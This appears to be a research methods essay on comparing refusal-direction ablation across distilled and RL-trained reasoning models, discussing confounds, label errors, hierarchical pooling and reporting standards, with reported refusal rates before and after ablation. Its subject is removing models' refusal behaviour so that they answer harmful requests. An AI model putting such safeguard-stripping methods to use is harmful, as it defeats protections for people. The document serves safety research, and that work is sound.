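Because the six students share a teacher, they may count as little more than one example of distilled models in general. The shared teacher is not a problem if the conclusion is only about DeepSeek's R1 students, since these six are nearly the whole population.

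### Route comes bundled with other differences

Reporting a separate average for each route keeps the mix of models from skewing the result, but models trained by different routes usually differ in other ways too. For example, gpt-oss-20b differs from the three distilled models in size and safety training. It also uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only a few of many parallel subnetworks process each token.

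If gpt-oss-20b scores 0.18 lower than the distilled models, RL may have lowered the score by 0.18 while safety training had no effect. The data would fit equally well if RL raised the score by 0.10 and safety training lowered it by 0.28. No statistical adjustment can separate the two effects when the only RL-trained model is also the only one with documented safety training.

Researchers also cannot correct for size with a standard adjustment, because its effect varies across model families and tests. Li and colleagues found that larger models were less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and R1-student families, but safer in the Gemma family. Deniz and colleagues combined nine kinds of safety, security and privacy test and found that scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, then leveled off. In the Qwen3.5 family, for example, scores rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion to 73.4 at 4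 billion, but gained only about 3 more points by 27 billion.

Ablating a single direction can affect refusal very differently across model families, even without reasoning training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this in three chat models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in Olmo 3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90.0% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1. Researchers who compared distilled models from one family with RL-trained models from another could mistake such a difference for an effect of RL.

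These differences between model families remain even when the training is matched. In the matched experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the refusal directions from all three training methods became more alike in Gemma's middle layers, but in Qwen's middle layers only those from plain supervised training and preference training did.

Some pairs of released models allow a fairer comparison than others:

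| Pair | What they share | What differs besides the use of RL |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No documented parent or teacher | Developer, size, architecture, safety training |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B | Developer and model family | Size, base checkpoint |
| QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Size and, reportedly, base checkpoint | Training data, length of training |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero and the supervised Olmo 3 Think checkpoint | Base checkpoint and size | Training data, including safety examples |
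| Skywork-OR1 and the R1 student it started from | Reportedly everything before RL | Little, but both are distilled |

*ReJump* compared QwQ-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and found that QwQ more often explored alternatives, checked its work and overthought. *ReJump* describes the comparison as "not strictly controlled" because the models' training data and duration may differ considerably. The study also measured reasoning text rather than activations.

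### Wrong labels can hide a difference or create one

Return to the method that works on 90% of distilled models and 40% of RL-trained ones. If two of the five models in a study's RL group actually learned only by imitation, the group's expected success rate is 60% instead of 40%. The apparent gap between the routes then shrinks from 50 points to 30. More generally, if a fraction a of the distilled group and a fraction b of the RL group have the wrong label,

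observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Yin and colleagues classed five of their ten models as RL-trained, but at least two of those five, Phi-4-reasoning and Hermes 4, reportedly had no RL stage. Only two or three of the ten may have been through RL, depending on which size of Qwen3-Thinking they used.

The formula assumes that mislabeled models behave like others trained by the same route. Phi-4-reasoning may not, because it started from a chat model with strong safety training. Counting it as RL-trained could make RL look safer even if RL had no effect.

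Other labels are ambiguous. Olmo 3 Think fits either group, and Gemma 2 9B, which Nguyen and colleagues used as an ordinary base model, was distilled from a larger model during pretraining. Researchers who call a model distilled should therefore specify when the distillation took place.

### Applying this to the published ablation scores

The ablation scores from Yamaguchi and colleagues are the most direct comparison of the two routes so far. They cover 24 prompts that all four models refused before ablation, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (a detailed and convincing harmful answer).

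| Direction ablated | Average of three distilled models | Range among distilled models | gpt-oss-20b | Gap between routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (CoT) | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| End of prompt | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Ablation appears to work better in distilled models based on the CoT scores, but the gap almost disappears with end-of-prompt directions. With either direction, the distilled models differ from one another much more than their average differs from gpt-oss-20b.

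The gap of 0.18 would be unremarkable even if the three distilled models were independent. Their CoT scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so a fourth distilled model from the same population would typically differ from their average by about 0.20 × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.23.

The gap also comes entirely from the two R1 students, which average 0.80. Qwen3-8B is distilled too, but from different teachers, and it scored 0.50, slightly below gpt-oss-20b. The scores therefore divide more clearly by whether a model was distilled from R1 than by whether it was distilled or RL-trained.

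The comparison also depends on the treatment of unfinished outputs, which count as 0 in the table. If we count only finished outputs, gpt-oss-20b's end-of-prompt score rises to about 0.94, while the distilled average stays near 0.58. RL-trained models would then seem far easier to ablate. But excluding unfinished outputs isn't clearly better, because they may be the cases where the model would have kept refusing.

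After ablation, the distilled models and the RL-trained gpt-oss-20b refused similar shares of the full set of 487 prompts. With the CoT direction ablated, the distilled models refused 3.9% on average and gpt-oss-20b refused 3.5%. With the end-of-prompt direction ablated, they refused 7.6% and 7.0%. But before ablation, gpt-oss-20b had refused 93.4%, compared with an average of 42.8% for the distilled models. Ablating the CoT direction therefore lowered gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate by about 90 percentage points and the distilled models' average by about 39. A researcher who reported only these decreases could call the RL-trained model more than twice as susceptible.

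Even the result for gpt-oss-20b is disputed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that ablating an end-of-prompt direction in this model coherently reversed only 4% of refusals, and ablating a direction from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw much less damage from their own chain-of-thought direction, which left 4.1% of outputs unfinished.

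Differences in prompts, in the layers edited or in the definition of coherent output could explain the conflict. The conflicting results for gpt-oss-20b differ by much more than the two routes do in the table. Because it is the only RL-trained model in the comparison, any error in measuring it carries over in full to the average for its route.

### When pooling makes sense

A mixed suite is the right way to test claims about any model that writes a chain of thought. In all four models above, fixing the chain of thought made the outcome more consistent, and ablation reduced refusal. Because the models have different training histories, we can't easily attribute these results to one developer's data. But the pooled results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation much more in gpt-oss-20b than in the R1 students.

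The practical argument for pooling is that the samples are small. With one RL-trained model, nobody can estimate how much RL-trained models vary. A hierarchical model is a useful compromise. It estimates an average for each route but pulls it toward the overall average, and it pulls harder when the route includes few models:

estimate = w × route average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

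Here n is the number of models in the route, σ is the standard deviation among models that took the same route, and τ is the standard deviation among the routes' true averages. The overall average gives more weight to routes with more models.

For the CoT scores, if σ is 0.20 and τ is 0.10, w is 0.43 for the distilled models and 0.20 for gpt-oss-20b. The estimates become 0.67 and 0.62, and the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.05. If τ is 0.50, the gap falls only to about 0.16. Two routes are too few to estimate τ reliably, so the result depends heavily on the value the researcher assumes for it. A larger study could also include effects for teachers and base families, which are easier to estimate because there are more of them than routes.

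Such a statistical model has to treat the language models as a sample. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats the questions as a sample but the models as fixed. It compares six models on 1,497 shared questions and finds that claims about which model is better need to account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. This is the right approach for ranking those six models, but it does not show how a seventh would behave. Similarly, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated up to 25 answers for each of the 24 prompts, or up to 600 per model. More answers would make each model's score more precise, but there would still be only one RL-trained model.

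### Is training route the right division?

Dividing models by route could also mislead if another factor, most obviously safety training, explains the results better. Safety can differ greatly within a single route. Yin and colleagues found that supervised safety training alone made two R1 students much safer, and the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 differed widely in safety depending on what the developers rewarded.

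Classifying models by both route and safety training shows what the intervention studies are missing:

| | No documented safety training | Extensive safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | R1 students | RealSafe-R1 |
| RL-trained | R1-Zero, Olmo 3 RL-Zero | gpt-oss |

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared R1 students with gpt-oss-20b, which differ in both training route and safety training. Adding RealSafe-R1 and an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model would help separate the two. If RealSafe-R1 responded to ablation like the ordinary R1 students, and RL-Zero responded like gpt-oss-20b, training route would be the better explanation. Safety training would be the better explanation if RealSafe-R1 instead responded like gpt-oss-20b and RL-Zero like the R1 students.

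However, the evidence for safety training is about how often models refuse, not how they represent refusal. Nguyen and colleagues taught every copy of a base model to refuse, and the refusal direction still depended on the training method. The training route could therefore have little effect on refusal rates but a large effect on refusal geometry. It makes sense to record the route, safety training and parent checkpoint for every model and test which best predicts the geometry.

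### What a study should report

The information a study needs depends on its replication target.

| Replication target | Models to test | How to report the results |
|---|---|---|
| Students of one teacher | Several students with different bases | Separately for each student, with its parent |
| Distilled models | Students of several teachers, made with more than one method | By teacher first, then overall |
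| RL-trained models | Several models with different parents and rewards | With each model's supervised stages and safety rewards |
| Any model that writes a chain of thought | Several models from each route | By route first, then overall |
| Inheritance by one student | The student, its parent and a sibling chat model | Transfer in both directions |

A study should name each model's exact parent checkpoint, teacher, and training stages. Researchers can partly check a model's lineage from its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models' weights are independent, and these tests showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B. But such tests can't identify a teacher that supplied only training text.

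Researchers should extract refusal directions separately in each model, both at the end of the prompt and in the chain of thought, because the better position differed even between two R1 students. Comparing directions across checkpoints by cosine also requires a baseline and a measure of reliability. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports both for Olmo 3 7B, where the cosine between the refusal directions of the base and Instruct models was 0.155. Some similarity remains between the two models, since 95% of cosines were below 0.070 for random directions matched to the variation in the model's activations. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99, so the low cosine reflects a real difference between the models rather than a noisy estimate.

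**Transfer.** A borrowed direction needs two comparisons, one with the model's own direction and one with a random direction:

transfer = (drop in refusal with borrowed direction − drop with random direction) / (drop with own direction − drop with random direction)

A value of 1 means the borrowed direction works as well as the model's own, and 0 means it works no better than a random one. Assuming random directions have no effect, the base-to-chat results from Du and colleagues give about 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.89 for the Qwen 1.5 chat model, and the average of 0.46 would describe neither model. Researchers should test directions from both the parent and a sibling, because success with a sibling's direction alone can't establish inheritance.

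"Ablation" can refer to procedures with very different effects. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* removed a direction by editing Olmo 3's weights, the model stopped refusing. When it removed the same direction from the model's activations at one layer, 33 of 100 responses to harmful requests changed from compliance to refusal, and only 17 changed from refusal to compliance. Studies should therefore specify where and how they ablate a direction. They should also report results with and without unfinished outputs.

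Studies need random directions as a control because ablating them can weaken refusal, as Winninger found in a small Qwen3 model. The same control helps to interpret damage to other abilities. In Llama 3.1, ablating the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions of the same size left it at about 74.7%, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, the ablation already lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, but the model still refused 90% of harmful requests, so a study that measured only refusal would have missed this loss.
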